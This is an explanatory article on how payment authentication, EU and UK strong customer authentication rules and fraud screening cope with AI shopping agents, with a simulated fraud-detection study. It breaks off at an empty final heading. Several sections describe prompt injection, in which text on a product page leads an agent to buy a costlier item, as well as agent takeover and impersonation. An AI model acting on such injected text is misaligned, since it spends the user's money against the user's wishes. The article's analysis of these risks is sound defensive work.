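# Payment authentication when the customer is an AI agent

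## Where does an online payment rely on a person?

Payment authentication is how a bank or other payment firm checks that whoever is trying to spend from an account is its owner. Online, the shop can't put the card in a reader or see the customer, so the industry built the check around things a person does at a screen, such as typing a password, tapping a phone, or reading an amount and agreeing to it. An AI agent can now search shops, fill a basket and start the payment on a user's instructions, and the user may see little of the process. How well the existing checks work with agents depends on what they assume about the customer, which is easiest to see in a purchase made without an agent.

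### From basket to settlement

A customer decides to buy a pair of €80 running shoes from an online shop by card. Besides the customer and the merchant, the payment involves three parties. The card issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The merchant's processor handles card payments for the shop. Strictly, a payment gateway connects the checkout to the card system and an acquirer collects the money, but one firm often does both. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the processor and sets the rules they follow.

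The customer enters the card details, or picks a wallet such as Apple Pay, and presses the button. According to Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work* (2025), the gateway then encrypts the details and passes them to the acquirer, which asks the issuer for the €80. That request travels over the card network, as a diagram in *What happens when a consumer uses a debit or credit card*, from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), shows. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment. Its answer returns by the same route, and the shop tells the customer. This takes a few seconds, and no money has yet reached the shop. Settlement, the transfer from issuer to acquirer to merchant, can take up to a few days.

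Many online purchases go through 3-D Secure before the request for money goes out. This protocol belongs to EMVCo, the technical body that manages the card industry's shared specifications. According to EMVCo's *EMV 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022), the merchant sends the issuer data about the transaction, the payment method and the customer's device, and the issuer decides how much proof of identity to require. For most transactions it requires nothing further, so the customer clicks and the payment goes through, according to EMVCo's *Delivering Convenience and Confidence* (2022). A new device, an unusually large amount or an unexpected type of purchase can lead the issuer to ask for a one-time passcode, the answer to a question or a fingerprint. Issuers in the EU and the UK have less freedom to skip these checks, because the law there requires two proofs of identity unless an exemption applies.

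### Identity, agreement and suspicion

Authentication checks who is there, while authorization concerns whether the customer agreed to the payment. A payment can have one without the other. A thief who has the customer's phone and PIN will pass authentication for payments the customer never agreed to, and a customer who wants to pay will fail it if the phone's battery is flat.

The word "authorization" is confusing because it can mean either the customer's consent to a payment or the card issuer's decision to approve or decline it. The European Central Bank's *Glossary of Terms Related to Payment, Clearing and Settlement Systems* (2008) defines authorisation as consent to transfer funds, but elsewhere describes the card issuer as the institution that authorises transactions. For payments by AI agents, the customer's consent is the sense that matters, and the issuer's decision is better called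 approval. Under the glossary's definition, a third party can also give consent on the payer's behalf, so the idea of a delegate is much older than AI agents.

EU payment law is fairly flexible about how a payer consents. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a payer may consent before or after a payment, or to a whole series of payments at once, in any form allowed by the contract with the payment service provider (a bank or other regulated firm that holds accounts, issues cards or carries out payments). Subscriptions rely on this kind of standing consent, with the customer agreeing once to the later payments. Authentication is much less flexible because, as Taylor Wessing notes, the accepted methods are tied to a person. An agent can fairly easily pass on its user's consent, but it has no fingerprint to scan.

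Fraud screening, the remaining check, requires nothing from the customer. The merchant, the processor and the issuer each compare a payment with what they know of ordinary and fraudulent ones, and block it or demand more proof if it looks suspicious. They can miss fraud, but they can also refuse a legitimate payment, an error known as a false decline. EMVCo's 3-D Secure leaflet repeats an estimate by the consultancy Aite Group that losses from false declines would reach $443 billion worldwide by the start of 2021, nearly seventy times the losses from fraud. The leaflet promotes a product meant to reduce false declines, so the ratio may be exaggerated. It still helps explain why issuers prefer to approve a payment from a familiar device without interrupting it, and why it is so important that the device reliably indicates its owner is paying.

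### What the customer proves, sees and hands over

The European rule on proof of identity is called strong customer authentication, or SCA. When a payer starts an electronic payment, the payment service provider must check at least two independent elements from different categories. The categories are knowledge, something only the customer knows, such as a PIN; possession, something only the customer has, usually a registered phone; and inherence, something the customer is, such as a fingerprint or a face. "Independent" means that breaking one element should not break the other. Approving the €80 in a banking app with a fingerprint uses two elements, the phone as possession and the fingerprint as inherence. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rules, observes that this design assumes a human who enters a PIN, offers a biometric or answers a phone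 notification, and that no current rule explicitly provides for anyone else.

For remote payments, the customer must also know what the proof is for. Dynamic linking is the requirement that the authentication code work only for the amount and payee that the payer saw and agreed to. A code for €80 to a shoe shop cannot be used to pay that shop €115, or to pay €80 to a different shop. The code is not tied to the goods, so it remains valid even if the shop sends the wrong shoes.

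Online grocery orders have already raised the problem of the absent customer under this rule. The European Banking Federation, the banks' trade association, asked the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, about orders whose final price depends on weighing the goods. The goods may be picked at four in the morning, when the customer is not logged in and cannot easily authenticate again, and the federation argued that a second check would add nothing to security. The EBA's answer, *Dynamic linking*, granted only part of what the federation wanted. When the exact price is known in advance, the final amount must equal the one the customer agreed to. Otherwise, a final amount at or below what the customer agreed to may go through without a second check, but for anything higher the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment.

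The third protection is the payment token, which stands in for card or account details and works only under set conditions. EMVCo's examples are tokens that work only on one device or only on one merchant's website. If thieves steal tokens tied to the shoe shop from its database, they can do little with them elsewhere. Freshfields reports that card networks have begun to extend the method to agents, with single-purpose tokens on which the consumer can set spending and usage controls. A token limits where money can go, but it gives a bank no information about why somebody sent it there.

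### When software does the shopping

A payment agent is software built on a language model (a program that reads text and writes text in reply) that chooses purchases or starts payments for a customer. The shopping assistants on many retail sites only suggest products and leave the buying to the person. Taylor Wessing describes a payment agent that searches different websites for an item of the right category, color, size and price, orders and pays for it without further input from its user, and keeps buying if the task requires several purchases.

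Where the agent runs affects what the shop can observe and what the agent can access. An agent in the customer's own browser works inside the customer's signed-in sessions, on the customer's device and internet connection. The shop sees the same laptop and saved address as before, though software is now moving the pointer. An agent on a provider's servers reaches the shop from a data center, either through a browser running there or through a direct link to the merchant's systems, so the shop has no history with the visitor. A browser agent can typically reach whatever its user is logged in to, possibly including mail and other shops. A server agent has only the logins and payment credentials that someone has given it, which may be few or many.

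Suppose the customer who bought the €80 pair had instead told an agent to buy running shoes for at most €120. The €80 pair fully matches the request. Another pair, at €115, is also within the limit, but nothing in the request favors it. The customer would pick the €80 pair, and so would a good agent.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, distinguishes between "human present" and "human not present" payments. When the customer is present, they approve the finished purchase. When they are not, they approve only the conditions for a purchase in advance. AP2's example is an instruction to buy shoes once the price falls below $100. In both cases, AP2 relies on signed records of what the customer agreed to.

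While shopping, an agent may encounter prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it in order to change what it does. This can work because a language model takes in its user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, with no dependable way to tell which words carry the user's authority. Someone who profits from the €115 pair can therefore get the agent to buy it without a stolen card or password, if the agent reads their text while comparing shoes and acts on it. The resulting payment comes from the customer's real agent, uses a genuine credential, goes to a real shop and stays under the limit the customer set.

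In first-party fraud, the authorised party causes the loss, so evidence of identity does not help to separate good payments from bad. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of how well fraud detection handles agents that spend money, puts agent payments in this category by design, because the party using the credential is the one that received it. This is slightly too broad, since Freshfields also lists attackers who impersonate an agent, and identity checks are still useful against them. They do not help when the agent is genuine but has been misled.

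### What the checks take for granted

AP2's documentation says that today's payment systems rest authentication, authorization and liability on a person dealing directly with a trusted interface, and that agents break this assumption. AP2 is meant to replace that arrangement, so its developers have reason to describe it as broken. But organizations with a large stake in the old arrangement say something similar in milder words. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's agentic payments task force, wrote that the assumptions behind traditional commerce do not necessarily apply when a consumer tells an agent to buy within set limits and is absent when the payment happens. The draft framework that EMVCo (2026) released on 1 September is meant to help card payments by agents work securely across different firms' systems.

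In the subscription and grocery examples, the customer is absent at the time of payment but has already chosen the payee. With an agent, the payee, the item and the time of purchase can all be undecided when the customer agrees, and software then decides them. According to *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), a person who clicks Buy on a trusted page proves both identity and intent at once. When an agent clicks instead, each needs separate evidence. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) contrasts conventional checkouts, which keep authorization close to payment, with agent payments, which may spread authorization, payment, settlement and delivery across different parties and times. David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, asks whether the bank is then supposed to authenticate the consumer's identity or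 the agent's delegated authority.

When the customer buys the €80 pair unaided, the payment system leans on six assumptions that an agent puts in doubt:

1. The authenticated person made the choice. The finger on the sensor belongs to whoever picked the shoes, so proof of identity doubles as some evidence of intent.

2. The approver sees and understands what the approval covers. Dynamic linking puts the amount and the payee in front of the customer, and presumes that the customer reads them and knows what they are for.

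3. Behavior on the page reveals who is acting. A familiar device and an ordinary way of moving through a shop suggest a familiar customer, and anything that moves like a machine suggests a fraudster's script.

4. Payments arrive at human speed. Many fraud systems raise an alert at a burst of payment requests, Freshfields notes, since a burst usually means that someone has taken over an account. An agent can produce one in seconds for perfectly good reasons.

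5. Any deception targets a person. Warnings at the checkout exist to make a human being stop and think. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the London think tank in December 2026, Arzu Abbasova writes that fraudsters now have to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

6. The customer can withdraw permission before much money has gone. Someone who buys one pair at a time and regrets it is out by the price of one pair. An agent with permission for a series of purchases can keep spending until its user notices and the cancellation reaches whoever is still accepting the payments.

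## Can an agent's purchase pass strong customer authentication?

European law turns two of those assumptions into duties for banks, through strong customer authentication (SCA) and dynamic linking. Software cannot supply the customer's proof of identity, but an agent's purchase can still go through lawfully if the customer supplies it, or if the payment falls outside the SCA requirement or under one of its exemptions. These cases differ considerably in how much the bank learns about what the customer wants, and lawyers regard only some of them as settled.

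### When a bank must ask for proof

Article 97 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when the payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that could lead to fraud or other abuse, such as adding a card to a new wallet. For remote payments, it also requires dynamic linking. The UK wrote the same requirements into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU.

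The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since 14 September 2019, sets out the detailed rules. When a customer passes the check, the two elements produce an authentication code that the payment service provider may accept only once. Nobody should be able to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the provider must block further tries, at least temporarily. The provider must also ensure that only the customer is associated with the credentials and devices involved, which is hard to reconcile with software holding the customer's passwords.

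An agent can check its user's account more easily than it can pay from it. Once a customer has authenticated, then for 180 days the bank may show balances and the last 90 days of transactions without a further check. A payment needs either a fresh proof from the customer or an exemption. Under each payment exemption, the provider "shall be allowed" to leave out SCA, so neither the customer nor the agent's developer can insist on an exemption, and a bank that distrusts agents may ask for a fingerprint every time.

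The law has no separate rules for agents. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a March note from the law firm Osborne Clarke, says that agent payments in the EU remain subject to PSD2 and the SCA standards. Its open questions include what counts as valid authorization and what satisfies SCA once a customer has delegated the task.

### Fraud with and without the check

SCA has a good record against the fraud it was meant to stop, mostly the use of stolen credentials. The first joint fraud report by the EBA and the ECB, in August 2024, found lower fraud rates on payments with SCA than on payments without it, especially for cards. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where SCA may not apply. The EBA (2025) put payment fraud in the area at €4.2 billion for 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023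 but still only about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. It judged that SCA remains effective against the kinds of fraud that were most common when PSD2 came into force.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication. Banks tend to skip the check on payments they already consider safe, which lowers the fraud rate of the unchecked group, and payments to distant countries differ from domestic ones in many ways besides authentication. Low-value contactless payments, in which a person taps a card at a till, also made up 79% of card transactions without SCA in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Their fraud rate is a poor guide to what would happen if software made large numbers of remote purchases without a check.

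The shift in fraud losses toward credit transfers is the more relevant finding for agents. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* states that fraudulent credit transfers rose 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, while card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) calls credit transfers the blind spot of strong customer authentication. The EBA points to the growing manipulation of payers, in which a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, so the victim passes every identity check.

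A misled agent produces much the same record at the bank, with genuine credentials and a genuine customer behind a payment that the customer did not want. But the fraudster has to persuade a program rather than a person, and that program may be shopping for many people at once. Osborne Clarke expects the risk to escalate faster with agents unless they are constrained by limits, monitoring and some way to stop a payment or demand more proof. The firm offers no measurements, but it seems right about the direction. SCA's good statistics come from fraud in which the criminal lacks something that the customer has, whereas an agent that buys the wrong thing already has everything it needs to authenticate the payment.

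### The customer approves each purchase

In the simplest arrangement, the agent shops and the customer pays. The agent puts the €115 pair in the basket, the bank sends a request to the customer's phone showing the amount and the shop's name, and the customer approves it with a fingerprint. Under the existing rules this is an ordinary online purchase, because the customer has proved who they are and agreed to pay a specific sum to a specific payee.

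Strong customer authentication (SCA) works as usual for an agent's purchase only if the customer completes it personally. Some banks send a one-time passcode by text message, and an agent that can read the customer's messages could enter the code itself. The bank would then have evidence that somebody with access to the customer's accounts was present, which is not quite what SCA is meant to establish. The European Commission's regulation requires providers to guard against the use of possession elements by unauthorized parties, and to limit the damage if a multipurpose device is compromised. Its drafters had no reason in 2017 to consider whether an agent to which the customer has given access is an unauthorized party. Using a fingerprint on a phone that the agent cannot control avoids the problem.

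One approval can also cover purchases from several shops. For a batch of remote payments, the regulation allows a single authentication code that is specific to the total amount and to the payees. An agent could therefore choose shoes from one shop and socks from another, then ask its user to authenticate once for both purchases, but it must have chosen every payee before it asks.

For the €115 pair, dynamic linking works as the regulation requires. The customer's code is valid only for that amount at that shop, and the bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen against tampering throughout the process.

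But the agent made its choice before authentication began. Suppose that text on a product page led it to pass over the €80 pair. The phone still shows the true price and the true shop, and the code is valid. The regulation does not require the bank to show the item, and the bank has no record of the alternatives. Since the customer had allowed up to €120, a request for €115 gives them no obvious reason to refuse. To object, they would have to know that a suitable pair was on sale for €35 less, which is what they had asked the agent to find out.

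The rules go some way towards letting a customer authenticate a spending limit in advance without having to approve the purchase later. The EBA's answer about grocery orders allows the final price to be lower than the agreed one. For cards, the regulation also allows a code specific to an amount that the payer agrees to have blocked, as with hotel deposits. Both allow for an uncertain amount but assume a known payee. An instruction such as "running shoes for at most €120" names no shop, so the code, which must be specific to both amount and payee, cannot be tied to a payee. An agent that only waits for a price to fall at one shop could perhaps fit within these rules, but one that compares shops does not unless its user approves the final choice.

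### A standing permission for a merchant

Subscriptions avoid repeated checks in two ways. The narrower one is the regulation's exemption for a series of recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, provided that the customer passes SCA when creating or amending the series and for the first payment. This exemption is of little use to an agent because it covers a €12 monthly charge but not shoes bought at whatever price the agent finds.

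Merchant-initiated payments face fewer limits. The customer authenticates once and agrees that a merchant may charge the card later, as with a phone bill that varies from month to month. Article 97 applies when the payer initiates a payment, so it does not cover a charge that only the merchant initiates. The EBA has accepted this reading, provided that the customer takes no part in triggering the charge and that SCA took place when the customer gave the permission remotely. Because these payments are outside Article 97 rather than exempt from it, the regulation's caps on amounts and its fraud-rate thresholds do not apply to them.

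Suppose a customer lets a shoe shop charge up to €120 as soon as a pair in the right size goes on sale. The shop notices its own discount, charges the card and ships the shoes, and this looks like a merchant-initiated payment. If the customer's agent instead watches the price and places the order, the order comes from the payer's side, even though the shop can submit the charge in the same form and the customer may be asleep in both cases. If the agent's act counts as the customer's own, the payer has triggered the payment and SCA applies. Whether it counts depends on how the law regards delegation to software, which Osborne Clarke treats as unresolved.

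Even where the legal basis is sound, the bank has little evidence that a particular charge is within the customer's permission. The customer proved their identity when they gave that permission and agreed to its terms, and nothing later confirms that the charge complies with them. Often only the merchant can check this, and it gains from the sale. PSD2 partly makes up for this with a conditional right to a refund when the payee initiated the payment.

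A standing permission also covers only one merchant. An agent that buys from several shops would need a permission at each, or its provider would have to become the payee, collecting the customer's money and buying the goods itself. The second solution fits SCA well because the payee never changes. But the customer's bank would see only the provider's name on every payment, not the shops, so its fraud checks would have less information than they have today.

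### A list of trusted shops

Banks may let customers draw up a list of trusted beneficiaries and then skip SCA for payments to anyone on it. Creating or changing the list requires SCA, so an agent cannot add a shop by itself. The exemption does not limit the size or number of payments, but the bank must keep monitoring transactions for fraud.

A customer who lists the shoe shop as a trusted beneficiary has vouched for the shop, but not for any later order. The €115 pair would go through without further authentication, and so might five pairs. The list still gives some protection against a misled agent, because paying an unlisted account requires fresh authentication. It gives none if the seller who gains from the more expensive pair is a genuine shop on the list. SCA during listing also doesn't help when the customer has been fooled, and European Business Magazine reports that criminals already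 exploit trusted-beneficiary listings by coercing their victims.

The trusted-list exemption is clear enough for a person who orders directly. But its text covers cases "where the payer initiates" the transaction, which raises the delegation problem again in reverse. A developer who hopes to use both the trusted list and merchant-initiated payments will need the law to treat the agent's order as the customer's own act for the first but not for the second.

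### Small and low-risk purchases

A provider may skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €30, but it must track these exempt payments and require SCA again once the earlier ones total more than €100 or number more than five in a row. Neither pair of shoes qualifies, but the socks might. This is one of the safer exemptions for an agent because SCA returns automatically. An agent making bad purchases in rapid succession will use up the allowance in seconds and then need its user to authenticate. On any reading of the rule, the loss on one account before then is less than €200.

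The exemption for transaction risk analysis covers larger sums. A provider may skip SCA on a payment it considers low-risk if its fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate, which is lower for larger payments. The fraud rate is the value of unauthorized or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days.

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
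|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card fraud rate of 0.06% means €60 of fraud in every €100,000. A bank with a rate of 0.1% may skip customer authentication for the €80 pair, which falls in the lowest band, but must authenticate the customer for the €115 pair. A manipulation that raised the price from €80 to €115 would therefore unintentionally bring the customer back into the process. At a bank with a rate of 0.05%, both pairs could go through without customer authentication.

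To use the exemption, a provider needs a low fraud rate and must also analyze each payment in real time. It cannot use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending or behavior by the payer, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer or a high-risk location of the payee. An agent in the customer's own browser may trigger none of these conditions, but an agent in a data center uses an unfamiliar device in an unfamiliar place, and could lose the exemption on purchases that its user fully intended. The exemption may therefore favor agents in the customer's browser, where the bank is least able to notice them.

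The customer provides no proof of identity at the time of such a payment. The bank infers from past behavior that the customer is probably there, which has no bearing on whether the shoes were a sensible choice. The rule itself is settled, but it is not settled how its list of warning signs applies to an agent that behaves unlike its user with the user's approval.

Banks have a reason to be careful, because fraud on exempt payments counts towards the same rate as fraud on authenticated ones. A provider that exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters has to stop using the risk exemption in that band, for all its customers, until the rate has been back under the limit for a quarter. A bank that was too relaxed about agents could therefore have to ask customers who have never used one to authenticate more often. This incentive works only if the bank records the misled agent's purchase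 as fraud. If the customer permitted up to €120 and the shop delivered the shoes, the bank may well record the payment as legitimate.

Providers may omit SCA when a business pays through a dedicated process that is not open to consumers, if the national authorities are satisfied that the process is at least as secure as PSD2 requires. A company's purchasing agent might qualify without any dispute over fingerprints, because the authorities assess the security of the whole process.

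### A token from an earlier authentication

The most tempting solution is to have the customer authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and to give the agent a token as evidence. The agent would present this token with each purchase. A bank could learn from it, among other things, which customer enrolled the agent and within what limits.

Under current law, a token from an earlier authentication does not replace SCA on the purchase itself. An authentication code works only once, and dynamic linking ties it to a specific price and shop. If the customer authenticates on Monday and the agent picks an unfamiliar shop on Friday, Monday's authentication does not cover the purchase. A token could carry the proof only if the customer had already approved that price at that shop, in which case the customer has approved the purchase in the usual way. A token stored on an agent provider's server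 also does not fit easily under possession, and it would be only one of the two elements the law requires.

A similar issue has already come up in open banking, where licensed payment initiation service providers start transfers from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. In December 2025 someone asked the EBA about banks that issue tokens linked to a customer for a long period rather than to a particular payment order. The questioner argued that such tokens allow new payments without a new check, which would undermine dynamic linking. The EBA rejected the question in May 2026, saying that its earlier answer to question 7261 already covered the matter. The argument therefore has no official standing, although it follows the wording of the regulation closely.

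Tokens can still add a control on top of the legal requirement. Osborne Clarke recommends that the payment system confirm that a request comes from an authorized instance of the agent, belonging to an identifiable provider and user, and check what the agent may buy, from whom and for how much. The firm also recommends recording who consented, which limits applied and whether the bank asked for more proof. These measures help in a dispute, but the purchase still needs the customer's approval, an exemption, or a merchant that properly initiated the payment.

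### Rules under revision

The EU is about to replace PSD2. In November 2025, negotiators reached a provisional deal on a directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state (Morrison Foerster, *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, 2026). The compromise texts followed in April 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

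The regulation still has to be signed and published. It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so it will start in October 2028 at the earliest. Until then, agents in the EU will buy under standards that the Commission drew up in 2017.

The reform began as a June 2023 proposal, before consumers had agents that could pay. For merchant-initiated payments, the proposal would require SCA when the customer gives permission remotely, but not for later charges that the customer does nothing to trigger. This would write the EBA's interpretation into law for phone bills, but it would leave open whether an agent's order counts as the customer triggering the charge.

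The UK has chosen a different method. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), open from 14 July to 6 October, repeats a commitment to revoke the SCA provisions in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, can write its own authentication rules. The Treasury accepts an earlier review's findings that the standards reduced fraud but created burdensome friction for customers, and it wants rules that focus on outcomes. After revocation, the FCA could keep existing requirements where they remain appropriate.

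In the consultation, the Treasury also says that the 2017 regulations predate the development of AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In question 15, it asks how the rules need to adapt, giving authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments as examples. The Treasury wants the UK to lead the world in payments by agents. It also plans a legal right of access for variable recurring payments, a form of standing permission for bank transfers.

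An outcomes-based rule could help where European law does worst, when nobody has chosen the payee yet. The present standards demand a code for one amount and one payee. The FCA might instead accept a customer's authenticated agreement to a set of conditions, plus evidence that the purchase met them. But both pairs of shoes meet the condition of at most €120, so this rule would also let the €115 pair through, and the customer would no longer see the price before paying. To do better, the FCA would have to require conditions that distinguish a good purchase from a merely permitted one, and a bank would find "the cheapest pair that fits" much harder to check than a maximum price.

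## Which fraud signals fail when the shopper is software?

When a bank skips customer authentication because a payment looks low-risk, fraud screening is the only check left. That screening relies on records of past payments, and until recently software made almost none of those payments. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

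### How a fraud score works

A fraud score estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent. A bank or card network trains a statistical model on past payments whose outcome it knows, and this training determines how much each piece of information, or signal, raises or lowers the estimate. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, 500 data elements are checked in each transaction, across more than 200 billion transactions a year. The bank sets thresholds for approving payments with low scores and declining those with very high ones. For the rest, it asks the customer for more proof or has an analyst review the payment.

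One unusual signal is rarely enough to block a payment. A new laptop adds a little suspicion, while a new laptop in a foreign country, buying something expensive at three in the morning, adds a lot. These signals are fairly independent when the shopper is a person, but when it is an agent running on a server, the device, location, hour and page use can all look unusual for the same harmless reason. A fraud model trained on few agent purchases may therefore count that one reason several times.

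### Signal by signal

Device recognition uses stored cookies and traits such as browser version and screen size to check whether the customer has used this machine before. An agent in the customer's own browser passes this check, but the bank can no longer infer that the owner is at the keyboard. An agent on a provider's servers fails it, and the provider may run thousands of nearly identical browsers for different people. To a shop, those browsers can look like one machine paying with many people's cards, which is the same pattern a thief creates by working through a list of stolen cards.

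Shops and banks estimate a shopper's location from the internet address. For a browser agent, the location is right but reveals little. A server agent pays from a data center, possibly abroad, and few people shop from data centers. The bank could learn to treat that data center as normal for this customer, but then a thief who broke into the customer's account with the agent provider would also be ordering from a normal location.

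Some banks and shops also measure typing and pointer movement, because people type unevenly and software usually does not. When an agent works in the customer's browser, the customer often signs in by hand before the agent takes over. A bank would expect to see the same change in behavior if a criminal had taken control of the computer remotely. An agent running a browser on a server leaves no trace of the customer's habits. An agent that connects directly to the merchant's systems never loads a page, so the bank has to score the payment without this signal.

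Purchase history remains more useful because it is tied to the account, not the device. The bank can still compare the amount, the shop and the type of goods with what the customer usually buys. But a good agent shops differently from its user. It compares stores the customer has never heard of, and it may buy at night if the price drops then. It may also handle larger purchases, and the amount is typically one of the strongest signals in a fraud model. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, relays Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200.

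Purchase history is also the signal least likely to catch a misled agent. If a customer has bought running shoes before for about €100, a €115 pair won't look unusual to the bank. Once the agent has been shopping for a year, its own choices make up much of the history. If it has been favoring overpriced shops, another overpriced purchase will look normal.

Payment frequency fails as a fraud signal because legitimate agents can pay in bursts. An agent that splits a shopping list among six stores can make six payments in under a minute, wherever it runs, and the issuer will see a burst on one card. Agents that run on servers also cause bursts at the merchant, which may receive hundreds of orders from one provider's IP addresses within minutes of a sale starting. This is hard to fix because raising the limits would let these orders through but also give more time to someone who has taken over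 an agent and wants to spend quickly.

### Good agents declined, misused agents approved

These changes make fraud screening more likely both to approve fraudulent purchases and to decline legitimate ones. Server agents are more likely than other agents to be wrongly declined, since they look like bots or stolen accounts even when they do what their users want. Visa says merchants must now distinguish malicious bots from authorized agents, because blocking an authorized agent loses a sale. Visa has an interest in this claim because it earns money when sales go through, but merchants also lose money when legitimate purchases are blocked.

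Banks can also make the opposite error and approve a misused agent because it looks like the customer's usual one. Browser agents are more exposed to this because they inherit the customer signals that banks trust most. A server agent becomes exposed too once the bank is used to it. An attacker can take over the agent, or just mislead it with text on a product page, without changing its device or location.

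Banks can detect some agents, but detecting an agent does not show whether it is doing what the customer wanted. In October, Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026) and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that US banks had found AI agents they had not vetted operating inside customers' accounts.

### A test on synthetic payments

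Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, measured how well a fraud system might handle both errors. Ogunsusi is a credit and fraud risk manager at American Express, but the data came from a public set of 1,296,675 computer-generated card transactions, not the company's payments. About 0.6% of the transactions (7,506) were fraudulent. Ogunsusi attached 1,422 simulated agents to these transactions, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope, and then added 12,317 payments representing five kinds of attack.

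The study began with ordinary card fraud that didn't involve AI agents. Ogunsusi trained four kinds of model on 80% of the transactions and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, did best overall. It caught 95% of the fraud, and about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. Logistic regression, a simpler method, caught 75%, and only 7% of its alarms were correct.

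Ogunsusi then gave XGBoost more information in stages and repeated the test ten times. With basic transaction data, its average F1 score was 52%. F1 combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding the customer's past behavior, such as usual spending, time since the last payment and earlier purchases from the same merchant, raised the average to 67%. Adding the agent's identity, trust score and limits raised it only to 69%. These scores are lower than the 79% XGBoost reached in the opening comparison, and Ogunsusi does not explain why, so the gains between stages are more informative than the scores themselves.

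The complete system combines the fraud score with fixed rules about what each agent may do, then approves, reviews or rejects the payment. Its results varied greatly depending on the attack.

| Simulated attack | Detected | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | All rejected |
| Someone abuses the authority given to an agent | 100% | All rejected |
| Agent departs sharply from its usual pattern | 99.77% | 97.79% sent to review |
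| Attacker poses as a trusted agent | 99.73% | 83.46% sent to review, 16.15% rejected |
| Attacker manipulates or takes over a genuine agent | 72.27% | 72.52% sent to review, 27.29% approved |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the simulation defined some payments as outside an agent's scope, and the system had a rule rejecting such payments. The row for compromised agents is more informative because the attacker uses valid credentials, so the system has to rely on behavior. The system approved more than a quarter of those payments. The true figure for a misled agent could well be higher, since its purchases may differ less from the customer's habits than the simulated ones did.

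The study is less informative about false declines. Ogunsusi attached the agents to transactions generated for people, so the genuine agents shopped at the same times and places, and for the same amounts, as simulated people did. A real agent that buys from an unknown shop at four in the morning has no counterpart in the data. The system still sent 1.03% of legitimate transactions, about 2,650 on the paper's figures, to review or rejection, which the paper describes as a relatively low burden. The system also flagged 977 fraudulent payments, which made up 83% of the fraud by value, and automatically approved the other 524 (35% of fraudulent payments), which were mostly small.

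Ogunsusi states that the results come from a controlled simulation and that the system needs testing on real agent payments. The results are good evidence that valid credentials make an attack harder to detect, but a poor guide to how often a bank would stop a customer's well-behaved agent.

### More agents, more false alarms

Because fraud is rare, even a small error rate on genuine payments produces more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank screens a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 950 of them. The model wrongly flags 0.28% of genuine payments by people, which was XGBoost's rate in Ogunsusi's opening comparison, and an assumed 5% of genuine payments by agents.

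| Agents' share of genuine payments | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,800 | 25% |
| 2.5% | 3,980 | 19% |
| 10% | 7,510 | 11% |
| 30% | 16,940 | 5% |

The amount of fraud and the model are the same in every row. Each percentage point of genuine payments that moves from people to agents adds about 470 false alarms, so the bank's analysts have to find the same 950 frauds among more alerts. A lower error rate for agents would mean fewer false alarms, about 3,500 at a 1% error rate and a 10% agent share.

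The 2.5% row is plausible. The British retailer John Lewis said in September that searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5%, from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report. That figure covers searches rather than purchases, though, and many of the searches may come from people who finish the order themselves.

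A bank could relax its thresholds for agents until it flags them as rarely as it flags people. With agents making 10% of genuine payments, this would remove about 4,700 false alarms a day. It would also let through more payments by misused agents, because the relaxed thresholds would apply to a customer's usual agent no matter who was controlling it. With better information, the bank could relax the thresholds for only some agents, and the obvious first step is to identify which agent is making the payment.

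### Agents that identify themselves

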